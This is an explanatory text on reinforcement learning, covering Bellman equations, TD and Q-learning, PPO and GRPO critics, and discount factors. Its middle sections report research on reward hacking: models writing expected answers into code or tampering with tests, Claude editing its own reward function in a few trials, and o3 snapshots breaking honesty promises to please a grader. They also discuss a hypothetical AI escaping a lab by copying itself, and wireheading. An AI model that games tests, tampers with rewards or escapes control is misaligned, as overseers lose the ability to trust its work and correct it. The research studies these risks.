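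The same thing happens in any problem with γ below 1 and bounded rewards. Take two sets of guesses, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. For a given action, both calculations use the same reward, so their results differ only through the discounted guesses for the next state. The gaps between those guesses average at most D, so the results differ by at most γD. Since this holds for every action, the best results also differ by at most γD. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses this argument for a worker who must accept a wage offer or wait for another.

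The equation therefore has only one solution. A sweep leaves any solution unchanged, so two solutions with a gap of D would still have a gap of D after a sweep. But a sweep reduces the gap to at most γD, and γ is below 1, so D must be zero. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists and that the sweeps approach it from any starting point. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) applies the theorem to both the fixed-policy equation and the one with a maximum, and Bista does the same for Q. After k sweeps, the largest error is at most γᵏ times the original error, a bound Rawat traces to David Blackwell's 1965 work. *CertRL* proves convergence in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

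When a colleague told Bellman that his principle was not rigorous, he replied that it was not even precise, according to the memoir excerpted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. Bellman thought a good principle should guide the intuition.

Without discounting, the argument can fail. The equation for the serviced machine becomes x = 6 + x, which has no solution, and each sweep adds another 6. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) studied an undiscounted problem of inspecting and repairing a machine and proved that, under certain conditions, the total grows in proportion to the number of stages. The sensible aim in that problem is to minimize the average cost per item. A textbook from QuantEcon, an open-source economics project, builds much of its theory on a different property, that raising the guesses never lowers the updated values. This can hold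 even where the gaps do not shrink.

The best action is often clear long before the values converge. In the machine example, servicing has the highest estimated value from the second sweep onward, but V(good) takes 39 sweeps to come within 1 of its limit. Bellman remarked in 1954 that the policy matters more than the value function, and suggested improving policies directly.

Howard (2002) recalled reaching a similar idea through his work on catalogue mailings for the retailer Sears, Roebuck. His model had about 50 states, with transitions every season, and the reward was the profit from a transition minus the cost of the catalogues. Value iteration produced a policy that gave up some immediate return for better future transitions. The predicted gain in profitability was a few per cent, worth several million dollars a year, and the results closely matched this when Sears used the policy on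 all its customers.

The runs were slow on a vacuum-tube computer, so Howard developed a more direct method, policy iteration. It computes the exact values of one policy, switches to whichever actions look best under those values, and repeats until nothing changes. Starting from "always run", V(good) is 28. Servicing once and then running would give 6 + 0.9 × 28 = 31.2, so the method switches to servicing. Always servicing has a value of 60, and running still gives only 28, so the calculation stops.

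### What the method assumes

The designer has to choose a state that is Markov. In Bellman's 1955 paper, a machine's age is enough as long as technology doesn't change. When newer models keep improving, he adds the calendar date, because whether to replace a five-year-old machine depends on what is on sale. The designer doesn't have to know how much the date matters, but does have to realise that it might. A little forecasting is therefore still needed, as is some measuring, since the agent must be able to observe whatever the state contains. In the 1957 inspection problem, faults can stay hidden, so the state records how many items the machine has made since somebody last checked each possible source of trouble.

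The Bellman equation adds the current reward to the discounted value of what follows, so a point of reward must count the same whatever the agent earned before. The designer therefore still has to put every good on one scale, and some goals cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards.

The calculation needs transition probabilities, or at least samples of what happens after each action. For Sears, these came from special runs of the company's addressing system. The calculation still depends on a forecast, but only of the next step rather than the whole future. An error in that forecast can still change the answer. If running a good machine wore it out only some of the time, running it would be the better choice whenever the chance of wear was below one in nine. An owner who believed the chance was 10% when it was really 100% would run the machine and ruin it, even with the calculation done correctly.

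Knowing the transitions doesn't always make the problem solvable, either. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a Rubik's cube, which a person may understand completely and still be unable to solve. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ legal positions, according to Rawat, so no computer can sweep through them all. Programs for such problems estimate values from experience and generalise between similar states.

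Finally, the reward has to be right, so the designer still has to do all the work of weighing, measuring and spelling out the objectives. Bellman doubted that people could often do this for problems involving society, writing in the memoir that "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise".

The proof of convergence does not protect against a wrong reward, because it holds for a proxy r̂ as well as for the true reward r. Suppose a faulty meter credits a serviced machine with 2.5 a step instead of 6. Always servicing now appears to be worth 25, while running first is still worth 28. Value iteration converges at the same rate as before, and the agent runs the machine until it is worn.

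## Temporal-difference error: learning values from experience

To account for wear using value iteration, an agent has to know how likely each action is to wear out the machine. In most problems, these probabilities are unknown. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses experience instead. After each step, the agent compares its estimate for the state it just left with the reward it received plus the estimated value of the state it reached, then uses the difference to correct the earlier estimate.

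### Correcting one estimate with the next

Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r. If its estimates satisfied the Bellman equation, V(s) would equal the average of r + γV(s′) over all the steps it might take from s. The TD error is the gap on this one step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent uses the error to adjust its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the gap the agent closes with each update. A positive error means the step went better than expected. Once the estimates are right, the errors average to zero, though individual errors remain because outcomes still vary by chance.

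V(s′) is also an estimate, so the agent is correcting one estimate with another, which is called bootstrapping. This can work because the later estimate uses the reward and state that actually followed, which weren't available for the earlier one.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates the idea with a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecast is a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learning method waits until Saturday to adjust its forecast for days like Monday according to the weather. A TD method raises that forecast as soon as Tuesday's comes in. If a wet Saturday counts as a reward of 1 and γ is 1, the TD error is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and with α at 0.5 the forecast for days like Monday rises to 62.5%.

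The TD forecaster can spread the work over the week and has less to remember. Sutton also argued that TD methods usually learn faster and predict better. Suppose an unusual cloud pattern on Monday leads to a familiar kind of Tuesday, one that has brought rain on Saturday nine times out of ten, but this Saturday is dry. A method that waits for the outcome has only this one example of the pattern, so it lowers the forecast. A TD method moves the forecast towards 90%, because Tuesday's estimate already sums up many earlier weeks. This advantage depends on the Markov condition. If the cloud pattern affects Saturday in some way that Tuesday's weather doesn't reveal, the TD method won't learn that effect.

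The two approaches are closely related, because the error in a forecast is the sum of the later changes. If the forecasts from Monday to Friday are 50, 75, 60, 80 and 90%, and it rains on Saturday, the changes are +25, −15, +20, +10 and +10. They add up to 50, which is how far Monday's forecast fell short of 100. Sutton used this to define a family of methods called TD(λ), in which each change also adjusts earlier forecasts, with a weight of λᵏ for a forecast made k steps before. When λ is 0, only the latest forecast changes. When λ is 1, the corrections add up to those of a method that waits for Saturday's outcome.

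The basic update predates Sutton's work. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its evaluation of each position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next.

### A corridor with one reward

A corridor of four cells shows how an agent can learn the value of every cell from a single reward. The agent starts in the first cell and walks to the right. Leaving the last cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. With γ at 0.9, the true values of the cells, from first to last, are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. All the agent's value estimates start at zero, and its learning rate is 0.5.

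On the first walk, every TD error is zero until the final step, where it is 1 − 0 = 1, so only the last cell's estimate changes, to 0.5. On the second walk, stepping into the last cell gives an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the third cell's estimate becomes 0.225. The final step then gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the last cell's estimate rises to 0.75.

| After episode | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
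|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The designer wrote only the reward at the end of the corridor, and if someone lengthens it, the agent can relearn the values from that same reward.

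In this corridor, a method that waited for the outcome would learn faster. After one episode, its estimates would be 0.365, 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5. Nothing here is random, so one outcome is reliable and the agent gains nothing by using earlier estimates. Bootstrapping helps when chance affects the outcome and many routes pass through the same states.

### Q-learning and TD-Gammon

To choose an action using V, the agent must know which state each action leads to. It can avoid this by learning Q instead. Chris Watkins introduced the best-known method, Q-learning, in 1989:

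Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The part in brackets is again a TD error, but the value of the next state is now the highest estimated value among its actions.

In the example of the machine that wears out, a partly trained agent might estimate 20 for running a good machine, 40 for servicing it, and 15 for a worn machine. If the agent runs the machine, it earns 10 and finds the machine worn. The reward plus the discounted value of a worn machine is 10 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.5, so with α at 0.5 the estimate for running rises from 20 to 21.75. If the agent services the machine instead, the same calculation gives 6 + 0.9 × 40 = 42, and the estimate for servicing rises from 40 to 41. With enough practice the two estimates approach 28 and 60, the values found earlier by value iteration, though nobody has told the agent that running causes wear.

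To learn this, the agent has to run machines until they wear out, so it needs a supply of them or a simulator. It must also sometimes take actions that look bad in order to learn what they lead to. Q-learning can estimate the value of the best policy while the agent follows another that explores more, which is called off-policy learning. If the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action, keeps trying every action in every state, and reduces its learning rate at a suitable pace, its estimates converge to the optimal values.

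Backgammon has far too many positions for such a table. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network, TD-Gammon, to estimate the outcome of a game from the position on the board. The program played against itself and used TD(λ) to adjust the network after each move. It reached the level of expert human players with a reward that depended only on how games ended. Tesauro gave later versions some hand-made features of the board as inputs, but the network still had to learn from play how much each one mattered.

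In 2015 Google DeepMind reported similar success with Q-learning and a larger network. Its deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score, at a level comparable to a professional games tester's.

### What estimation adds to the problem

An agent that estimates values from limited experience makes forecasting errors that it would avoid by computing them exactly from a correct model, and bootstrapping spreads these errors to the estimates for earlier states. Suppose the estimate for the last cell of the corridor is 2 instead of 1. The estimate for the cell before it will then move towards 1.8, the next towards 1.62, and the first towards 1.458. If the values are stored in a table, the error is temporary, because the agent keeps receiving 1 at the end and the corrected estimate spreads back in the same way.

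Convergence is less certain with a neural network than with a table. The network uses the same parameters for many states, so improving one estimate may worsen another, and some error may remain however long the training lasts. If each round of updates introduces an error of at most ε, the accumulated error can reach ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε when γ is 0.9 and 100ε when γ is 0.99. Bista lists the belief that convergence results for tables carry over to neural networks as a common pitfall in the field.

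Taking the maximum in Q-learning biases value estimates upward. For example, if a state has ten actions that are all truly worth 0, and their estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. An agent that uses the maximum therefore overestimates the state's value by that much on average. If new errors of the same size entered at every later step and γ were 0.9, the overestimate would build up to about 15.4.

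Overestimation does little harm if it raises every action's estimated value equally. But the errors are usually largest for actions the agent has rarely tried, so those actions are the most likely to look better than they are. The agent would usually pass over an action known to be worth 1 for the best-looking of ten untested actions worth 0. An agent that can try the chosen action will discover the mistake, but one that learns only from old records may never discover it.

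Double Q-learning deals with this by keeping two sets of estimates, learned from separate experience. The agent uses one set to pick the best-looking action in the next state and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example with ten worthless actions, the agent still picks whichever action happens to have the highest estimate in the first set, but the second set's errors are independent of the first's, so its estimate for that action is 0 on average. The method can also underestimate. When the actions differ in value, the agent sometimes picks an inferior one, and the estimate then falls short of the best action's value.

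Estimates can also grow without limit. Suppose a program uses one adjustable number, w, to estimate the values of two states, as w for the first and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and all rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. Let w start at 1, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1.

A step from the first state to the second gives a TD error of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so w rises to 1.08. This raises the estimate for the first state, but also the estimate for the second, which was already larger. Normally the next step corrects this, because the episode ends with no reward and w falls by 40%. If the agent learns from whole episodes, w therefore shrinks by about a third each time. But if its data contain only the first step, w grows by 8% at every update and reaches about 2,200 after a hundred updates.

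This example combines bootstrapping, function approximation (the shared number w), and off-policy data, in which states appear in different proportions from those the policy would produce. Removing any one of the three makes this example safe. Leemon Baird published a more elaborate counterexample in 1995, which Bista's textbook also sketches. DQN uses all three, and its designers kept it stable partly by using a target network, a copy of the network that supplies the estimate for the next state and stays fixed for a while between updates. This slows the feedback from an estimate to itself but doesn't guarantee convergence.

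Somebody therefore still has to choose a learning method and check that the estimates have not drifted away from the rewards.

### Critics and averages in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and each action is the next token, a word or part of one. The reward often arrives only at the end, for example when a program checks whether the final answer is correct. Hundreds or thousands of tokens may come before the reward, so the developers need a way to decide which ones deserve credit.

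Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate V for each partial text. It then combines the TD errors from each point onward into an estimate of the advantage:

Â = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

Here δ₁ is the TD error of the current step. A small λ makes the estimate rely heavily on the critic, which reduces noise but makes the estimate more vulnerable to the critic's errors. When γ and λ are both 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, as Sutton's intermediate forecasts do when the daily changes are added up, leaving the final outcome minus the critic's estimate at the current step.

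The critic requires a lot of memory and computation because it is commonly about as large as the model being trained, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) places GRPO in a wider family of methods that replace the critic with an average over sampled responses.

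The average estimates value, but only for the prompt, and it involves no bootstrapping. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a coding agent finds a bug on its tenth turn and breaks the program on its thirtieth, GRPO discourages both actions equally. An accurate critic would raise its estimate after the tenth turn and lower it after the thirtieth.

The open-source community largely gave up critics after DeepSeek got strong results from GRPO with its R1 model in 2025, but interest in critics returned in 2026, especially for long tasks. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains why one coding model's developers chose PPO. Their software splits a long session into pieces that start from different texts, which makes it hard to form groups for comparison. They could also give the critic information that the model doesn't see, such as test results, and they wanted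 to assign credit to single turns. *T1* (2026) describes an agent for command-line tasks with a critic as large as the 122-billion-parameter model it helps to train. Its developers set γ and λ to 1, so they use the critic's estimate as a baseline and do not bootstrap when they compute advantages. *AgentOPSD* (2026) tries to recover a signal for each turn without a critic, but it needs one extra pass through a teacher model.

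Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few sampled attempts. With more attempts, GRPO caught up, and in six of seven settings it overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic's intermediate estimates. They propose that a larger sample averages out noise but does not reduce the critic's bias. In the simulated control tasks, PPO without bootstrapping scored almost the same as PPO with a little.

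For agents doing long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO outperformed GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points with 128 or 512 attempts per update. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing time. With 2,048 attempts, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO needed 18 to 29% less computing time than PPO. Wei and colleagues trained each terminal agent only once, so the exact figures may be partly luck, but they found a similar pattern in mathematics problems, where they repeated each run three times. The choice between PPO's critic and GRPO's average therefore seems to depend on the length of the task and how much computing each attempt takes.

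### Plans judged by a learned value function

A program that plans ahead has to evaluate a plan by its learned values, because it can't collect the reward until it carries the plan out. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, bases an argument about AI safety on this fact in *The Technical Alignment Problem* (revised 2026). His subject is "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI with general abilities that learns in roughly the way he thinks the human brain does. One part of this AI proposes plans, a learned value function rates them, and a reward function written by the programmers corrects the value function after the AI acts.

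Such a system can go wrong even if the reward is exactly what the designer wanted. Many value functions fit the same history of rewards, and they may assign different values to a situation that has never come up. An AI that loses reward whenever someone catches it lying may learn a low value for lying or a low value for getting caught. Byrnes argues that the problem grows with intelligence, because an intelligent system comes up with new ideas, for which the value function has the least evidence.

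The system may also attribute an outcome to the wrong cause. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her twin, Jessa, the victim will be nervous around Jessa afterwards. The pain is real and the learning process works as usual, but the victim associates the pain with the wrong person.

Even simple agents show this kind of failure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Both behaviors earned the same reward as long as the coin was at the right-hand end of the level.

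Højmark and colleagues accept that further training typically reduces such errors. Once someone moves the coin, running to the right no longer earns the reward, and the estimates change. For small problems whose values fit in a table, the convergence results also suggest that more training will help. Byrnes worries about plans that leave no opportunity for correction. If an AI wrongly puts a high value on copying itself out of the laboratory and does so, a low reward afterwards comes too late to prevent the escape.

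Another reply is that a sufficiently capable learner, trained in enough different situations, will end up with a value function very close to the reward, because that predicts reward best. Byrnes answers that a value function that predicted reward perfectly would give a very high value to wireheading, which means breaking into the reward mechanism and setting the reward to its maximum, and that one that failed to predict this would, by definition, not match the reward. He concludes that a closer match is not always an improvement, and that designers should judge each change in the learned values by whether it brings those values closer to what they intended.

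The argument applies most directly to systems that use a value function when they act, as AlphaZero does when it searches for a move. A language model trained with PPO ordinarily uses its critic only during training and writes text without it. Byrnes himself says that one cannot draw conclusions about brain-like AGI from today's language models, whose abilities he attributes mostly to imitating human text. A policy can still generalise in unintended ways without a critic, as the coin example suggests, but it then does so because of what the policy itself has learned.

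### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

Turner's view that rewards shape behaviour without thereby setting a goal starts from how such a policy changes during training. He developed the argument in 2022 for policy-gradient methods, which include PPO. In its simplest form, the update to the network's parameters is

change = α × Â × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. The reward affects the update only through Â, which sets the size of the change and whether it makes the action more or less likely. The formula does not require the network to represent reward or to prefer actions because they bring it.

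Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner questions the fear that it will then seize the button and press it forever, since its training has built up habits of dealing with rubbish. If the robot cares about tidy rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into something that no longer tidies.

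He argues that convergence theorems do not settle whether a real agent will seek reward, because they assume that the calculation covers every state or that the agent keeps trying every action. Under those assumptions, value iteration would carry the high reward of a drug on the far side of the world back to the agent's current state, and the optimal policy would be to go and get it. But a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. He also rejects the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that seek it. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people mostly pursue other things. Training that selects for reward equally selects for anything that reliably comes with it, including tidy rooms.

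A Q-learning agent chooses the action with the highest predicted return, so its forecast of reward directly determines what it does. This gives some support to Gwern's side of the dispute, but it doesn't refute Turner's point about policy gradients. Byrnes's point also still applies, because the agent follows its forecast of reward, which can be wrong.

Turner accepts a different objection. One of his original arguments was that an agent early in training has not yet learned about reward, so training cannot strengthen thoughts about it. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In the follow-up post *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he withdraws that argument and says he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

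He still distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that people call reward hacking. One is finding an unintended way to pass tests, such as writing the expected answers directly into the code. The other is tampering with the reward signal for its own sake, and he finds little evidence of that. In one experiment, Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude step by step into editing its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

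Some readers of Turner's post doubted that the distinction matters much. One argued that models such as OpenAI's o3 optimise for reward in a weak sense. They try to "solve the task", and what counts as solving it is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, since it can include tampering with the tests. Another replied that a designer's strategy should depend on whether the model pursues reward. If it does, protecting the reward mechanism becomes more important, and the danger that the model has learned some unrelated goal largely disappears.

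Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's beliefs about reward affect its behavior. They took snapshots of o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, then trained two copies of each snapshot on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

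The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In 14 other coding tests involving harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later snapshots also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more strongly. Their responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less or not at all.

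These results make it hard to maintain that reward plays no part in a trained model's motives. Turner says he would be proved wrong by a model that reliably prefers a higher reward signal to a completed task and tries to influence the signal itself, and the results do not show this. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader for some further purpose. The snapshots had no safety training, so the figures do not show how a released model behaves.

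What a designer can do about a bad result depends on what the agent has learned. Moving the coin exposes an agent that has only learned to run to the right. But an agent that has learned to predict what the grader rewards will collect the coin wherever it is, as long as the grader checks for it, and will earn the same reward as an agent that does what the designer intended. More varied training can distinguish these two agents only if it includes a case where the grader's judgment differs from the designer's intention and the reward follows the intention.

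## The discount factor and what it does to the distant future

With γ at 0.9, servicing the machine at every step is worth 60 and running it is worth 28. With γ at 0.4, servicing is worth 10 and running is worth about 11.3, so even an agent that plans perfectly will run the machine and wear it out. The designer has changed only the discount factor, which many people treat as a technical setting.

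### Why designers discount

Designers have three reasons to discount, and only one of them concerns what they want.

The mathematical reason for discounting is that it keeps the return finite. Without it, a machine that earns 6 per step forever and one that earns 2 both have infinite totals, so the totals can't show which is better. If no reward is larger than R and γ is below 1, the return is at most R/(1 − γ). Any γ below 1 is enough, so this isn't a reason to choose 0.97 over 0.98.

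Later rewards may also matter less to the designer. A company that can earn 5% a year on its money should value a payment due next year at about 95% of the same payment today. Similarly, if a task has a 1% chance of ending after each step, a reward n steps later arrives with probability 0.99ⁿ, so an agent that maximises its expected total reward behaves as if γ were 0.99.

A lower γ makes learning easier. Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and sampled returns are less noisy when distant rewards have little weight. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that some applications use γ only for such algorithmic purposes. According to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), researchers have historically discounted at a constant rate for practical reasons.

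The Bellman equation uses the same γ for all of this. A designer who picks 0.97 because training runs smoothly at that value has also decided, perhaps without considering it, that a harm 100 steps away counts about a twentieth as much as the same harm now.

### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. If an agent earns a constant reward forever, its discounted return equals the undiscounted total over that many steps. A little over a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, so it isn't a cut-off, but the weights fall quickly from there.

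| γ | Effective horizon | Steps for the weight to halve | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.00003 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The change from 0.99 to 0.999 looks tiny but makes the horizon ten times as long.

The horizon is measured in steps, not seconds. A robot that makes ten decisions a second with γ at 0.99 has a horizon of ten seconds. If an engineer doubles the decision rate and leaves γ alone, the horizon shrinks to five seconds. To keep it at ten, the engineer has to raise γ to about 0.995.

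In a task that ends on its own, such as a game or a coding session, the designer can set γ to 1, as the developers of the command-line agent T1 did. The end of the episode then acts as the horizon, and anything that happens afterwards has no weight.

### Where the best choice changes

The value of always servicing the machine is 6/(1 − γ), and the value of running it is 10 + 2γ/(1 − γ). Both equal 12 when γ is 0.5. Running the machine is optimal when γ is below 0.5, and servicing it is optimal when γ is above 0.5.

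A threshold of 0.5 is easy to clear, because wear reduces earnings on the very next step. Harm that arrives late is harder to deal with. Suppose an act pays 1 now and costs 20 after 100 steps. Its discounted worth is

1 − 20γ¹⁰⁰

which is zero when γ is about 0.9705.

| γ | Discounted cost of the harm | Worth of the act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0005 | +0.9995 |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 0.98 | 2.65 | −1.65 |
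| 0.99 | 7.32 | −6.32 |
| 0.999 | 18.10 | −17.10 |

The agent goes ahead if γ is 0.97 but refuses if it is 0.98. If γ is 0.9, the agent refuses only when the harm is at least about 37,600 times as large as the gain.

The agent that goes ahead has made no forecasting error. It may know exactly when the harm will arrive and how large it will be. The reward function may also be right, since it subtracts the full 20 for the harm. More data or a better model of the world would therefore not change the decision.

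The designer could raise the penalty instead of γ. With γ at 0.97, a penalty of 22 is enough to make the agent refuse. But the penalty needed then depends on how long the harm takes to arrive, much as the penalty for wear depended on how many steps remained.

The threshold for γ also depends on the delay. If the harm arrived after 1,000 steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.997. So a designer who wants the agent to give late harms enough weight has to estimate how late they can be, which is part of the forecasting that recursion was meant to handle.

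### Tasks that never end

Some tasks have no natural end, such as routing internet traffic, keeping a warehouse stocked or cooling a data centre. Naik, Shariff, Sutton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is the wrong objective for these tasks.

An optimal policy is usually defined as one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can store a separate choice for each state. But a neural network usually can't represent every possible policy, and among those it can represent, one may be better than another from some states and worse from others, so there may be no optimal policy among them.

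For example, suppose a cleaning robot alternates between two rooms that look the same to its network, so it has to do the same job in both. Sweeping earns 4 in the first room and 0 in the second. Dusting earns 2 in the first and 3 in the second. With γ at 0.5, the values are as follows.

| Policy | Value from the first room | Value from the second room | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
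| Sweep | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Dust | 4.67 | 5.33 | 2.5 |

Sweeping is better starting from the first room and dusting is better starting from the second, so neither policy is optimal by the usual definition. A robot that could tell the rooms apart would sweep the first and dust the second, which is best from either starting room.

The designer could settle the matter by naming a starting room, or a probability for each room. Every policy then has a single expected return, and maximising it is an ordinary optimisation problem, so the paper's title is a little too strong. Naik and colleagues reply that this gives too much weight to the early part of a long life and to states that the agent may never visit again. Their reply is persuasive for a warehouse that should run well indefinitely, but less so if the owner needs the money early.

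They recommend maximising the average reward per step:

r̄(π) = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

By this measure, dusting scores 2.5 and sweeping scores 2, while always servicing the machine scores 6 and running it scores 2. The designer doesn't have to choose a γ. Bellman's undiscounted inspection problem had a similar objective, minimizing the average cost per item.

The average reward also has a recursive form:

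V(s) = E[r₁ − r̄ + V(s′)]

Each reward now counts only by how far it is above or below the average, which keeps the sum from growing without limit. The equation determines the differences between the values of states but not their absolute level, because it still holds if you add the same constant to every V.

Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so changing γ can change what it does. The choice of γ wouldn't matter if Q-learning instead maximised the average of a policy's discounted values over the states it visits, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. That average is r̄/(1 − γ). For sweeping, the average of 5.33 and 2.67 is 4, which is 2/(1 − 0.5). The policy with the highest such average therefore has the highest average reward whatever γ is.

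Average reward has a flaw too, because it ignores any gain or loss confined to a finite period. An agent that earns nothing for its first million steps and 6 a step from then on has the same long-run average as one that earns 6 from the start. The act that adds 1 now and subtracts 20 later doesn't change the average either if the agent can do it only once, but it lowers the average by 19 if the agent repeats it at every step.

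The method also makes computation harder. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that updates no longer shrink errors by a fixed factor, and that many algorithms assume the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption is false for the machine, which can't return to an unworn state once it is worn.

### Policies that are optimal for every γ near 1

In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell described a stricter standard. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ from some threshold up to, but not including, 1. Blackwell proved that every problem with finitely many states and actions has at least one such policy.

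The proof, as Grand-Clément and Petrik present it, rests on how a policy's value changes with γ. The Bellman equations for a fixed policy are linear, so their solution is one polynomial in γ divided by another. The difference between two policies' values has the same form, which means that it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. A finite problem also has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. There must therefore be a last crossing point below 1, after which no two policies change places. For the machine, the difference between servicing and running is

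(8γ − 4)/(1 − γ)

and its only zero is at γ = 0.5.

Unlike the average-reward criterion, Blackwell optimality rules out the act with the delayed harm even if the opportunity comes only once, because the act is a bad choice for every γ above 0.9705.

Blackwell optimality can also break ties between policies with the same average reward. In the version of the machine example where a mechanic restores a worn machine in one step, running earns 10 and 2 alternately, which averages 6, the same as servicing. But running earns the 10 first, so it has the higher discounted value for every γ below 1 and is Blackwell-optimal.

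This suggests setting γ very close to 1 and solving the discounted problem, but it is hard to know how close is close enough. We can calculate the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9705 because the dynamics are given in full, but an agent that learns from experience doesn't know the dynamics. According to Naik and colleagues, the right horizon depends on how long actions take to affect the reward.

Mathematicians can bound the threshold without solving the problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik gave a bound that needs no assumptions about which states lead to which, as long as the rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improved on such bounds for a wider class of problems that includes two-player games. Its bounds depend on the number of states, the largest reward and the precision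 of the transition probabilities, so computing them still requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

The bounds can't be small in general. Allamigeon and colleagues cite problems with n states in which the horizon has to grow roughly like 2^(n/3), which is about a million steps for 60 states. Mathematicians built these examples to be difficult, and an ordinary problem may have a threshold as low as the machine's. But setting γ high to be safe means that some learning methods need much more data, because the amount they need for a guaranteed result grows with the cube of the horizon. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies that amount by a thousand.

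### Experiments with long horizons

The machine with a mechanic shows one way a high γ makes learning harder. With γ at 0.9, the values of a good and a worn machine are about 62.1 and 57.9. With γ at 0.999, they are about 6,002 and 5,998. Only the difference between the two values helps the agent choose, and it is still about 4, but a network now has to detect it in values a hundred times as large.

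Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained simulated robots on 15 never-ending tasks, such as walking, swimming and pushing objects. They used four common algorithms: PPO and the off-policy methods DDPG, TD3 and SAC. Each combination had ten runs of three million steps. They compared results by how much the undiscounted average reward improved over random behaviour.

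Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the average reward in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. Some losses were trivial, such as less than 1% for a robot arm reaching for a target, but others were large, such as 42 to 75% for a walking humanoid that returned to its starting position whenever it was about to fall.

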